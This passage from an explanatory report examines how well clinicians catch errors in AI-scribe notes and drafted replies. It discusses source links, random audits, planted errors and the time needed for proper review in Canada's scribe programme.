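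Linking each statement to its source makes it faster to check. If a doctor can click on "olmesartan 20 mg" and hear or read the sentence it came from, she can compare the drug names in a few seconds. The AI assistant for default judgments, which quoted its sources, made students faster and more accurate. That trial tested the whole assistant, so the links may account for only part of the gain. Links can also reassure people who don't read the passage closely, as seems to have happened with the dermatologists.

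Links from the note to the transcript don't help a doctor find an omitted symptom, because the note has no sentence about it to click on. Software could use the same links to highlight the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the note refers to. Much of that text would be small talk, but the doctor could skim it and might see the remark about breathlessness. Like the fact list that helped the AI judges, the highlighting would give the reviewer something specific to look at.

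Producing drafts only on request means fewer drafts, and would have spared staff in New York the ones for messages that nobody answered. In the worked example with 20 useful drafts and 40 useless ones, removing the useless ones would cut approved errors by about a fifth, because the reviewer could spend the time saved on the useful ones.

A clinician who has to ask for a draft will usually have read the message first, so she may already have an answer in mind. But people may ask for drafts mostly when they are busiest and least able to check them. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and they still did worse when its advice was wrong.

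### Random audits and planted errors

An audit compares a random sample of approved texts with their sources. It is the most direct way to estimate how many errors get approved, because it includes errors nobody complained about. Worledge and colleagues used this method to check default judgments in Los Angeles, though not AI drafts. They found six defective judgments among 92, which means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, so a useful audit needs a larger sample.

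Auditors need to check AI-generated notes against what was said in the appointment. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. An auditor who treated a clinician's note as the correct version would therefore accept its errors as correct. A hospital that deletes its recordings immediately can't audit its notes properly, but it could ask patients for permission to keep a small sample for a few weeks.

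If a clinic approves 1,000 notes a week, auditing 2% of them at ten minutes each would take about three hours and 20 minutes. The audit comes too late to keep errors out of the record, but staff can correct the ones they find. Doctors might also read drafts more carefully if they know that someone may compare their notes with the recording.

Planting errors in drafts measures how often reviewers catch them. The software changes a dose or deletes a symptom in some drafts, then records whether the reviewer corrects the error before signing. Evans and colleagues similarly slipped known cancers into a hospital's routine mammograms. Planting errors could also make reviewers more alert, since people look harder for things they find more often.

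A planted error could stay in the patient's record. To prevent this, the software would have to reveal the error when the doctor tries to sign, then block the signature until the correct text is restored. A law firm could plant an invented case in a brief, as long as the filing program blocks any brief that still contains it. Some doctors will reasonably object to false information in a real patient's draft, and correcting it will take some of their time.

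If a clinic planted 100 errors and its doctors caught 33, it could be fairly confident that their catch rate was between about 25% and 43%. For one doctor who caught three of ten, the range would be 11% to 60%. Planted errors are therefore better for evaluating how a clinic works than for ranking its doctors.

### Can human review carry the weight?

In June 2026 a health policy working group met to discuss AI in Canadian medicine, with the Ontario auditor among the speakers. Participants agreed that human review remains a necessary safeguard against errors by AI scribes. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of the meeting, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk provided that buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. This is the opinion of a group that included many executives from health companies and insurers, and the summary gives no figure for how many errors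 reviewers catch.

*One note in three* takes the opposite view, that too much already depends on the clinician's signature. It was written by people who sell an alternative, but their view is supported by the experiment on draft replies, in which physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. However, human review fixed about seven in eight of the dictated notes with serious errors, and clinicians rejected most of a computer's wrong heart readings. People can evidently catch most errors in some kinds of machine output, at least when they have something to compare it with.

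The disagreement is therefore largely about whether clinics will pay for good reviewing conditions, including enough time to check each note. Canada's national scribe programme covers about 1.2 million appointments a month for roughly 10,000 clinicians, or about 120 notes each. Reading each draft for 45 seconds would take a clinician an hour and a half a month. Checking each one properly, at 4.5 minutes per draft, would take nine hours, or 90,000 hours a month across the programme.

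Clinicians could do some of this checking in the time the scribe saves them. About three quarters of the clinicians in the programme reported saving time, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. About half of those used it for other administrative or clinical tasks, which may have included checking notes, and roughly a fifth used it to see or take on more patients. Clinics that fill the saved time with appointments have more notes to check without any extra time for checking.

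The physicians in the Davis pilot found a serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. If Canadian drafts were similar, a clinician with 120 notes a month would receive about six with a serious error. She would approve about four of them at the catch rate from the draft replies, but fewer than one at the rate from dictated notes. Supporters of human review would need to show that clinicians using scribes catch errors at close to the rate from dictated notes, which a clinic could test by planting errors. More time alone won't bring clinicians to that rate for omissions if the transcript is no longer available.
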